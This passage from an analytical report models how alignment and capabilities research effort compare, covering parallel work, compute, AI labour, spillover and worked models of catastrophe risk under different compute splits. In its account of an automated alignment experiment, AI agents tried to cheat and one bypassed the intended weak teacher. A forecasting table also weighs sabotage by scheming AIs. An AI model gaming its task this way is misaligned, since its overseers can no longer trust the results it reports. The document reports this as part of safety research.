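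Another reply accepts that researchers work separately but denies that this slows progress as much as Soares's toy model implies. If each direction has the same chance of succeeding every year, with an average wait of 30 years, then the average wait for the first success among five independent directions is six years. That is the same as if five people had worked on one direction with no loss of efficiency. Soares's model gives a different result because every direction in it takes exactly 30 years, so none can succeed early.

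The truth is probably between the two. If every direction needs 10 years of groundwork and then another 20 years on average, the expected wait for the first to succeed is 10 + 20/n years for n directions. The wait is 30 years with one direction, 14 with five and 11 with 20. This is Amdahl's law again, with a serial share of one third.

More attempts also help if most directions fail. If each has a 5 percent chance of working, 20 independent directions have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success. The chance is lower if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all 20 share a fatal mistake, and that otherwise each has a 10 percent chance of working. Each direction still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 44 percent. A field whose members disagree about the basics, as Soares describes, is less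 likely to make one shared mistake. People still have to recognise which direction has succeeded.

### The same test for capabilities

Capabilities research has serial steps too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) criticizes standard growth models for letting technology advance arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

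Trammell proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, raw inputs or "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let people divide work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example. At any moment, this technology limits how much input a field can use, and inputs beyond that limit add nothing.

One of the two bottlenecks he identifies in AI research is the serial depth of experiments, since some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each run. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly say that their 2.3-fold multiplier means half the time or less on the same hardware, not the same time on half the hardware. More time gives researchers more rounds in which to learn from results, while a larger cluster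 only allows more experiments in each round.

The other bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Researchers who think alike duplicate more work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He thinks a shortage of raw inputs has usually limited progress more than the ceiling has, but the ceiling could become more important if automation makes research effort grow very fast. He also says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. One way to find out would be to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time, and see when extra agents stop helping.

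### Which field reaches its limit first

Yudkowsky thought that limits on parallel work would hurt alignment more than capabilities. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, a forum question, quotes his view that building safe AI takes more mathematics and insight, whereas people can assemble unsafe AI from many separate pieces. A reply cites Christiano as disagreeing, but the passage it quotes doesn't address whether safety work is harder to do in parallel. Christiano was asked about a world in which safety and capabilities both go 20 percent faster, and said it would make little difference to alignment. The question assumes that safety work can speed up as much as capabilities work, which Yudkowsky doubts.

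The table uses Trammell's ceiling to compare the fields. It shows the effective effort of 400 alignment researchers and 40,000 capabilities researchers under invented values of the ceiling.

| Alignment ceiling | Capabilities ceiling | Effective researchers | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 400 and 40,000 | 1 to 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 400 and 10,000 | 1 to 25 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 and 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
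| 100 | None | 100 and 40,000 | 1 to 400 |

If alignment and capabilities have the same ceiling on how much parallel effort they can use, the larger field reaches it first, and the headcount ratio exaggerates that field's advantage. Alignment is worse off than the headcount ratio suggests only if it is above its ceiling and that ceiling is less than a hundredth of the effort that capabilities can use. Soares claims, roughly, that alignment is already above its ceiling. If so, doubling the number of alignment researchers would raise the input ratio but produce almost no extra progress.

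Coordination also burdens the larger field more. According to Brooks's law, another result that *The Novelty Bottleneck* builds on, the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Among 400 people there are about 80,000 possible pairs, and among 40,000 there are about 800 million. In practice, fields split into teams that mostly ignore each other, which reduces communication but increases duplicated work.

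Alignment may still be able to use fewer researchers at once than capabilities can, because it lacks a common measure of progress. If two capabilities teams each find a way to train models with less compute, a third team can combine the methods and quickly check whether the savings add up. Two alignment teams that disagree about what the problem is can't easily combine their results. Agreeing on better measures could raise this limit. The limit will need to rise if alignment is to catch up by growing faster than capabilities, since a field that triples its inputs every year must soon find useful work for three times as many people each year.

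Serial work in capabilities research also gives alignment researchers more time. Suppose that the capabilities work left before dangerous AI would take ten years at some baseline level of staffing, and that 40 percent of it is serial. With ten times the baseline staff it would take 4.6 years, and with a hundred times it would take 4.06. Going from ten to a hundred would make the input ratio ten times worse for alignment, but bring dangerous AI only about six and a half months closer. That difference would hardly matter if alignment's longest chain of serial steps took two years, but if the chain took 4.3 years, alignment could be finished in time only at the lower level of capabilities staffing.

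## Inputs that headcounts miss and work that serves both sides

Researchers need chips for their experiments, and they increasingly hand work to AI agents. If two fields use people, chips and agents in different proportions, the ratio of their total effort can change while the ratio of their headcounts stays the same. Some work also advances both alignment and capabilities, so any input ratio depends on how we count that work.

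### One measure of effort from three inputs

The Jones law needs a single figure for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues build one from human researchers, experimental compute (the chips that run experiments) and AI labour, which they measure by the compute that runs AI models as researchers. Their rule is

growth in effort = the sum of (share of spending × growth rate) over all inputs.

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a doubling counts as ln(2), or 0.69, and a tripling as ln(3), or 1.10.

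The rule uses spending shares because they indicate how much each input contributes. A company that wants the most research for its money shifts its budget between chips and staff until an extra dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. If chips then take 60 percent of the budget, 1 percent more chips raises research effort by about 0.6 percent.

Suppose that in a year alignment and capabilities both double their staff, triple their experimental compute and use ten times as much AI labour. The table shows how much their effort grows under invented spending shares.

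| Field | People | Experimental compute | AI labour | Growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.0-fold |
| Alignment, few AI agents | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.7-fold |
| Alignment, many AI agents | 60% | 10% | 30% | 3.4-fold |

For capabilities, the sum is 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.10, so effort triples. Alignment's effort relative to capabilities falls by 11 percent if alignment uses few agents and rises by 13 percent if it uses many, although the headcount ratio is the same in both cases.

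The rule gives only the growth of effort, so it can show whether the effort ratio is rising or falling but not its level. Subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in total research spending gives the same growth rate. If a budget doubles while its inputs get 20 percent cheaper, effort grows 2.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

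Even for capabilities, outsiders know only part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI used an estimated 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs (You, 2025). Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of spending that goes to AI labour. This gap is serious because a hundredfold increase in AI labour would raise effort by 5 percent if its share is 1 percent, but by 150 percent if its share is 20 percent.

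None of these shares appears to be public for safety research. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent is safety's share of research compute, which doesn't show how the safety budget divides between salaries, experiments and agents. Spending shares may also be a worse guide in safety than in capabilities. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's managers refused a safety team's requests for chips. When that happens, the team's low spending on compute doesn't mean that more compute would add little.

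### Whether compute can replace researchers

If chips are scarce, a field might make up for the shortage by hiring people who design better experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this is possible by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

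Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per person. From these changes, they estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

The second version of their model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As AI models grow, a near-full-size experiment needs more chips, so its price rose faster than wages even though each chip-hour got cheaper. This version estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make people and large experiments almost perfect complements.

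The two estimates lead to opposite advice about hiring researchers without adding compute. When a field that starts with equal weights on researchers and compute increases only its number of researchers tenfold, its effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were right, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. But the second version has worse data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

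Neither estimate separates alignment from capabilities. Alignment researchers who can test their ideas on small models may need few chips, but those whose methods must work on the largest models need many.

### Spillover in both directions

Capabilities research gives alignment researchers models to study, and often makes those models safer in some respects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives several examples. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust to unusual inputs. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause harm by accident, and one that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible actions. The same improvements can also make a model better at causing harm deliberately.

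Alignment research also helps capabilities. Companies train language models to follow people's wishes by using human judgements of the models' answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that people prefer smarter models, so training on such preferences over ordinary tasks can amount to making the model more capable. Similarly, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate as well as more honest, and accuracy is a capability.

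Some alignment work may be necessary to make a useful product. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might throw away dusty valuables or rip open cushions to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy it until its makers had found a better way to specify its goal. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to do some alignment work, although methods that work for a cleaning robot may not work for a much more powerful system.

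Spillover changes the break-even ratio from the start of the report. Let u be the alignment progress that comes with each unit of progress by capabilities teams, and v the capabilities progress that comes with each unit of progress by alignment teams. Alignment then falls behind when

A/C < (q − u)/(1 − qv) × c/a,

as long as qv is below 1. With q = 1 and equal yields, a u of 0.3 on its own lowers the break-even ratio from 1 to 0.7, and a v of 0.3 on its own raises it to 1.43. If both are 0.3, they cancel out. If qv reaches 1, alignment work raises the safety requirement as fast as it helps to meet it, so more work of that kind cannot close a gap. (Gan's model of how a company divides its compute also includes spillover.)

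Nobody has measured u, but there is some evidence on how much alignment researchers depend on new models. An analyst used a language model to score 477 safety papers and posts, published from 2019 to 2025, by how much their main result depended on the most capable models of the time. Of these, 2.7 percent needed such models. In another 33 percent, stronger models helped but weaker ones were enough, and 64 percent used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3 percent needed the most capable models and 48 percent benefited from stronger ones.

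These shares are rough. When the analyst scored ten of the papers by hand, the classifier's scores matched for only five and were one level off for the rest, on a four-level scale. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where researchers probably depend most on the newest models. Still, the sample suggests that most alignment research could continue for some time if capabilities stopped advancing. Most of it does seem to depend on past capabilities research, since only 12 percent of the papers needed no AI model at all.

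### Judging work by its effect on the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers should show that their work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety score, then check whether it also raises general abilities, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. More cautious researchers would aim for methods that leave general abilities almost unchanged.

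Whether a method improves the balance between safety and capabilities depends on how safe the model would have been without it. Suppose models with 80 percent accuracy usually detect 60 percent of unusual inputs, and models with 90 percent accuracy usually detect 75 percent. A method that raises accuracy from 80 to 90 percent and detection from 60 to 75 percent improves the safety score only as much as any other equal gain in accuracy would. A method that raises detection to 70 percent and leaves accuracy at 80 percent improves the balance, even though its safety score is lower than the first method's.

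Some researchers argue that they need more advanced models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond that many neglected problems don't require better models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities, since so many people already work on that.

The proposal is harder to apply to methods whose effects spread later. Asking a model to "think step by step" contributed to reasoning models, a major advance in capabilities, though at first it looked like a modest way to get better answers. A test at the time of publication would have missed most of that effect.

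The same problem arises in a recent dispute over whether to make AIs better at philosophy and other conceptual thinking so that they can help with alignment. Critics expect the methods to spread to capabilities research, which also needs AIs that can reason well about questions that have no clear right answer. Defenders reply that training on one kind of task often improves performance on others only a little, and that AI companies already work so hard on general research skills that a philosophy dataset would add almost nothing.

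### How shared work changes the ratio

Work that serves both fields can even change whether an input ratio rises or falls. Suppose a company has 100 people who work only on alignment, 900 who work only on capabilities and 200 whose work serves both. It then hires 200 more people for shared work.

| Treatment of shared work | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| All counted as capabilities | 1 to 11 | 1 to 13 |
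| Split evenly | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3.7 |
| Counted fully on both sides | 1 to 3.7 | 1 to 2.6 |
| All counted as alignment | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1.8 |

The ratio gets worse for alignment under the strict rule that Dean and Larsen propose and better under the other three, so a critic and the company could cite the same staff list as evidence of opposite trends. Counting shared work on both sides is reasonable if its results are as useful to each field as a specialist's would be, but the right weights depend on what the work produces.

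Counts of alignment researchers may also leave out people who don't think of themselves as working on alignment. A forum essay argues that academics contribute a lot this way, for example through research on making models robust or transparent. It estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, then multiplies that number by the share of their work that is relevant to aligning very advanced AI:

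relevant share = (share on capabilities × overlap with short-term safety + share on short-term safety) × carry-over to advanced AI.

The author counts each unit of this work as 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, but still concludes that academics contribute at least as much as people who work on alignment explicitly, to within an order of magnitude.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If 90 percent of the work of 90,000 academics is on capabilities, 10 percent of that capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, another 5 percent of their total work is directly on short-term safety, and 10 percent of short-term safety work carries over to alignment, then the relevant share is 1.4 percent, or 1,260 people. After the 80 percent discount, they are equivalent to 252 alignment researchers, compared with an estimate of about 400 full-time safety researchers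 in 2022. If only 1 percent of short-term safety work carries over, the equivalent falls to about 25.

Critics mostly disputed the discount. One thought that explicit alignment researchers did about 70 percent of the work by value, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with the core problems. Another was so unsure of the discount that both 10 percent and 98 percent seemed possible. Others noted that alignment is not unusual in benefiting from related research, since nearly every cause does. The author later judged the argument sound but the numbers wrong.

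If academics' safety work counts towards alignment, their much larger body of capabilities work must count towards capabilities. Including academia therefore raises the estimate of total alignment effort, but it may not raise the ratio of alignment to capabilities inputs.

### Which field AI labour speeds up first

AI labour could soon outweigh all the human inputs, so relative progress depends a lot on which field can use it first. One forecaster compared five areas of safety research with five of capabilities research to predict which would be the first to progress ten times as fast as today with AI's help. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combined these ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and took a weighted average. Capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and safety areas 5.21, so the forecaster predicted that most capabilities areas would reach the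 tenfold speed-up first.

The table breaks down the gap of 1.24 points by factor. Higher ratings mean that AI can speed up the work more easily.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback and easy checking | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
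| Little risk of sabotage by scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Existing papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Feedback accounts for nearly the whole gap, since alignment has no agreed measure of progress. If feedback were as good in safety areas as in capabilities areas, the gap would shrink to 0.06 points. This supports the forecaster's advice to build more benchmarks and test environments for safety research.

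Compute is the main factor in safety's favour, because capabilities researchers often wait for chips and extra labour therefore helps them less. Its weight should depend on whether labour can replace compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the weight should be high. Safety would come out ahead if the weight rose from 2.5 to about 5.5. The ordering also depends on the area within each field. Research on better pretraining, which needs a lot of compute, scored below three of the five safety areas.

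One critic argued that capabilities research will get harder to automate as models improve. Researchers may have to run a new model for months to find out whether it is better at month-long tasks, whereas many safety experiments take minutes or hours. The forecaster also warned that the method ignores parallel work and researchers moving between areas. Cumulative progress matters more than which field first reaches a tenfold speed-up.

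Experiments with AI agents support the emphasis on feedback. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem of training a strong model with a weak model as its teacher, which imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

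Anthropic chose a problem with an unusually clear score, and notes that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research. Even on this problem, the agents tried to cheat, and one skipped the weak teacher after finding that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right. The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

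The agents made much less progress when they all had the same starting instructions, because they soon settled on similar ideas. Trammell expects this kind of duplication among researchers who think alike.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also worked only on failures that have benchmarks. Anthropic contrasts these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as discovering what a model knows but does not reveal. AI labour may therefore speed up work on benchmarked failures as much as it speeds up capabilities, while barely helping with the tasks that are hard to supervise. If alignment requires both kinds of work, average progress across the field will overstate how close it is to success.

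### Adding or multiplying human and AI work

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two views of how human and AI labour combine. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain total amount of research, and people and AIs each do some of it, so if AIs will soon do most of it, what people do now hardly matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AIs' work, so the AIs accomplish more when those people understand the problem better.

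The two models imply very different input ratios. Suppose alignment has 400 people, capabilities has 40,000, and each field gets AI labour equal to a million researchers. In the additive model, the effort ratio is 1,000,400 to 1,040,000, or almost equal. In the multiplicative model, where effort is the product of human and AI labour, the ratio is still 1 to 100. Today's headcount ratio will matter in the future only to the extent that the multiplicative model is right. Under the additive model, a forecaster would need to estimate how companies will divide their AI labour.

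Whitfill and Wu's σ covers both models if it is applied to people and AIs instead of people and chips. It is infinite in the additive model and 1 in the multiplicative one. If σ were close to zero, even a huge increase in AI labour would add little without more people to supervise it.

One reader of the post doubted that expert supervision would be the limiting factor for long. The reader expected the greater obstacle to be that people cannot safely use the most powerful models, and argued that researchers should therefore work on oversight now, which would help with every alignment problem. The author replied that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to say when a model is safe to use, and that learning to measure it requires fundamental research.

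Another reader found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because only then could they spot convincing wrong answers. That fits the multiplicative model, though AI help can also make a confused researcher's work worse. Anthropic's experiment supports both sides in part, since the agents needed only vague directions from people, but people had to design the scoring and disqualify cheating.

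### Whether stronger models help safety more than they hurt it

If capabilities speed up first, as forecast, progress in AI may make alignment fall further behind, but AI companies have long argued that it also helps alignment. Anthropic said in 2023 that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on frontier systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that year that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects the same AI systems that bring the risks to be useful if "pointed in the right direction".

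If he is right, stronger models raise *a*, the alignment progress that each unit of input yields. But they also tend to bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose that alignment researchers complete one unit of work a year now and will complete three a year once they have a much stronger model. If that model arrives in three years and dangerous AI in five, they complete 3 + 6 = 9 units before dangerous AI arrives. If faster capabilities research brings both dates forward by a year, they complete 2 + 6 = 8, because they still have two years with the stronger model but one year less before it.

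Alignment researchers gain from getting a helpful model sooner only if the period between that model and dangerous AI gets longer. In this example, they complete one unit of work a year without the model and three with it. If the model arrives in two years and dangerous AI still takes five, they complete 2 + 9 = 11 units. If the whole process speeds up and dangerous AI arrives only one year after the model, they complete 2 + 3 = 5. The case for stronger models is therefore much better if companies slow down once they have models that can help.

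In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months before the sequel, Amodei writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention "has time to keep up". This is consistent with believing that stronger models help safety research, since researchers benefit more from that help when they have longer to use it.

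## A worked model of compute divided between safety and capability

The value of extra time depends on how much safety work a company does in that time and how dangerous its models are while it waits. Gan includes both factors in a model of one AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

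At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and reaches the endpoint in 18 months. The ratio of safety to capability compute is 1 to 10, so safety gets 9 percent of research compute, somewhat more than the 6 percent Anthropic reported.

### The three equations

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the endpoint. It advances at

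pace of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^(1/2).

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, and K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ is the speed of research for a given amount of compute. It rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

The exponent of one half is the elasticity of the pace with respect to compute. Halving x cuts the pace to 71 percent of its original value, which would delay the endpoint by 7.5 months if compute stayed constant. But compute keeps growing, so the slower company has more chips at each level than the faster one had. It reaches the endpoint in month 22.1, about four months late.

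The second equation gives the growth of safety knowledge, S, when safety research has a share s of compute:

growth of S = σ × (1/2 + 1/2 × (s/5%)^(1/2)).

The first half inside the brackets represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company learns from models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling s raises the second half by 41 percent, so total learning rises by only about a fifth. Even putting all compute into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

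Knowledge then lowers the hazard:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace of F) × e^(−S).

The function h is the danger per month of having a model of that capability in use, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model. Adding 0.69 to S halves both. Slowing down adds months of exposure to the first danger without changing the number of steps, but it gives knowledge more time to accumulate before the company builds its strongest models. If the total danger over the whole period is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

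### Where the inputs come from

At full speed, Gan's company has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. This figure and the 18 months come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The project's forecasters gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

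Nobody has measured σ, the productivity of safety research. The forecasters guessed that a government cap on each company's risk could lower the 75 percent to around 40. Gan modeled that cap as a 12-month pause at the start and chose σ so that the pause would produce the 40 percent. This gives a σ of 0.086 a month, so a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

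Gan also assumed the three compute shares and put three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the upper half of the capability scale, which the company crosses in the last three months.

Suppose the company takes compute from customers to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent and leaves capability research at 50 percent. Under these judgments, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the pause would have lowered that chance only to 50 percent, σ is lower and the same safety share leaves a 62.9 percent chance. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the higher safety share lowers it to 16.3 percent, the same proportional cut in total hazard as in the first case.

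### When the shares stay constant

Solving Gan's equations for a few other constant shares gives a test of the input ratio.

| Change from full speed | Capability share | Safety share | Ratio | Endpoint | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 1 to 10 | Month 18 | 75% |
| Halve both | 25% | 2.5% | 1 to 10 | Month 22.1 | 75% |
| Double safety | 50% | 10% | 1 to 5 | Month 18 | 65% |
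| Halve capability | 25% | 5% | 1 to 5 | Month 22.1 | 66% |

In these cases the ratio predicts the danger well. Halving capability research helps about as much as doubling safety research because the delay gives safety knowledge four more months to grow. But this similarity depends on the fitted σ. If safety research added nothing to the company's knowledge, doubling it would have no effect, while halving capability research would increase the danger by adding months of exposure.

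### The same cost to customers, spent earlier

Customers lose some service when their compute goes to safety. Under a plan that holds safety at 14.8 percent, they lose about two months' worth over the takeoff period. Gan looked for a better plan with the same total loss. The best one that changes the shares only once puts 25.8 percent into safety until capability reaches 0.3, in month 12, and 5 percent after that. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52.1 percent.

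| | Constant plan | Early plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of safety to capability in month 6 | 1 to 3.4 | 1 to 1.9 |
| Ratio in month 15 | 1 to 3.4 | 1 to 10 |
| Ratio of total compute over 18 months | 1 to 3.4 | 1 to 3.6 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 57.7% | 52.1% |

An auditor who visited in month 15 would find the safer company spending no more on safety than one at full speed. Total compute would also mislead the auditor, because the early plan uses about 5 percent less safety compute over the whole period. To rank the two plans correctly, the auditor would need to know when each company did its safety work and how much it had learned from that work.

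The early plan works because knowledge protects every later model, and most of the danger comes at the end. By month 12, the plan has produced enough extra knowledge to make the hazard 25 percent lower than under the constant plan. Customers lose no more than under the constant plan because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at first, so each percentage point of compute moved to safety takes less from them. Finer adjustments add little. With twelve stages, the safety share starts above a third and falls to 5 percent by month 15, and the chance of catastrophe is 51.0 percent.

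Spending compute on safety early could be a mistake if stronger models make safety research much more productive. In Gan's model, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute can rise over time only if the productivity of safety research more than triples during the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project expects stronger models to help with alignment, and considers extra time most valuable late in the takeoff.

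The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests when a company should take a 12-month pause from capability research and move the freed compute to safety. With the fitted inputs, pausing immediately is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Pausing immediately is still best if productivity triples over the period. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value by the endpoint, the best date moves to month 9.2, but pausing immediately still achieves most of the benefit and is only 3 points worse. In this model, waiting is better only if both conditions hold.

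### How productive safety research has to be

The same companion paper examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly hazard and delay. The hazard limit is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The company may finish at most 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, use of the final model alone would carry a hazard 57 times the limit, so the company must halve that hazard 5.8 times. If all its compute goes to safety research and σ is at its fitted value, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the company needs at least 17.2 months of learning. It has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed plus the permitted delay. If σ is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of its fitted value, no division of compute can keep both promises.

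This minimum is optimistic, because a company that puts all its compute into safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore also works out a plan that a company could carry out. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it and the rest can go to safety, a safety-to-capability ratio of 7 to 1.

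The plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Under the plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. Nobody has shown whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

The effect of productivity is easiest to see when the compute shares are fixed. One plan in the companion paper gives 25 percent of compute to safety and 7.7 percent to capability research, a ratio of more than 3 to 1, and delays the endpoint by a year.

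| Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% |

In every row, Gan adjusts the underlying danger so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a company with 32 times the full-speed ratio faces a slightly higher risk than one at full speed, because it spends longer at each dangerous level.

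### When safety work also advances capability

Gan tests spillover by also counting a fifth of safety compute as capability compute. A company with 14.5 percent of its compute in safety then reaches the endpoint about a week early, and its chance of catastrophe rises by only 0.6 percentage points. The effect is small because the added compute is small relative to what capability research already uses.

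Spillover has a bigger effect on how much safety research the company can do. In Gan's main case, finishing earlier frees the capability compute for customers sooner, which offsets some of the service they lost. A company that knew about the spillover could take more compute from customers for the same total loss and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 53 percent instead of 58.7 percent.

The danger is greater when capability research is small. The AI Futures Project suggests rules that would require 70 percent of compute to serve customers and 25 percent to go to safety, leaving 5 percent for capability research. It assumes that the safety compute would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute devoted to capability research. The ratio of safety to capability compute is 5 to 1, but half of the effective capability research would come from the safety budget, so the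 effective ratio is 2.5 to 1.

Because most research probably mixes safety and capability, the forecasters doubt that a regulator could tell the two apart. They would instead require companies to publish the code and results from the safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, since its rivals would share the benefits.

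### Developers in a race

Gan's company follows a plan, but real companies choose their own shares while competing with others. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who each divide their compute between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and a disaster hurts everyone. The two production functions are

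performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. "Safety" means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The elasticities are β for performance and α for safety, and the exponent θ describes how quickly better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

Substituting the first function into the second shows that safety is proportional to X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ). If a developer multiplies both inputs by c, their ratio stays the same but safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and both inputs grow 16-fold. The odds of avoiding disaster double if θ is 0.5, stay the same if it is 1, and halve if it is 1.5. The g used earlier for the safety requirement is θβ/α in this model.

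The same exponents determine whether cheaper compute makes AI safer. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely exactly when θβ exceeds α. They could not prove this in general, so they checked it by solving the model for many sets of values. They also note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does.

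Competition affects how developers divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy to one developer can make disaster more likely, but a large enough one can make it as unlikely as desired. Once rivals can no longer compete, the leader has less need to put compute into performance and can maintain a high level of safety. In that case, the better ratio of safety to capability compute results from weaker competition.

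Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the takeoff model to three competing companies. Requiring each to put 25 percent of its compute into safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If the companies could instead agree on the capability share that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months over the takeoff and the chance would be 4.1 percent, with safety still at 5 percent of compute. (This counts what the companies stand to gain or lose, but not what customers lose by waiting.)

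Such a slow pace requires cutting capability research to less than 0.1% of compute, by the model's first equation. The ratio of safety to capability compute rises above 50 to 1, although safety's share of compute never increases. Safety research has almost four times as long to work, which is enough to cut the hazard nearly 400-fold by the endpoint.

### Knowledge that fades and danger that continues

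All of Gan's baseline results depend on assumptions about what safety knowledge does and when the danger ends. The table compares the full-speed company with one that puts 14.5 percent of its compute into safety, changing one assumption at a time. The second company's ratio is 1 to 3.4 in every comparison.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With 14.5% in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
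| Early knowledge loses half its value by the endpoint | 87% | 77% |
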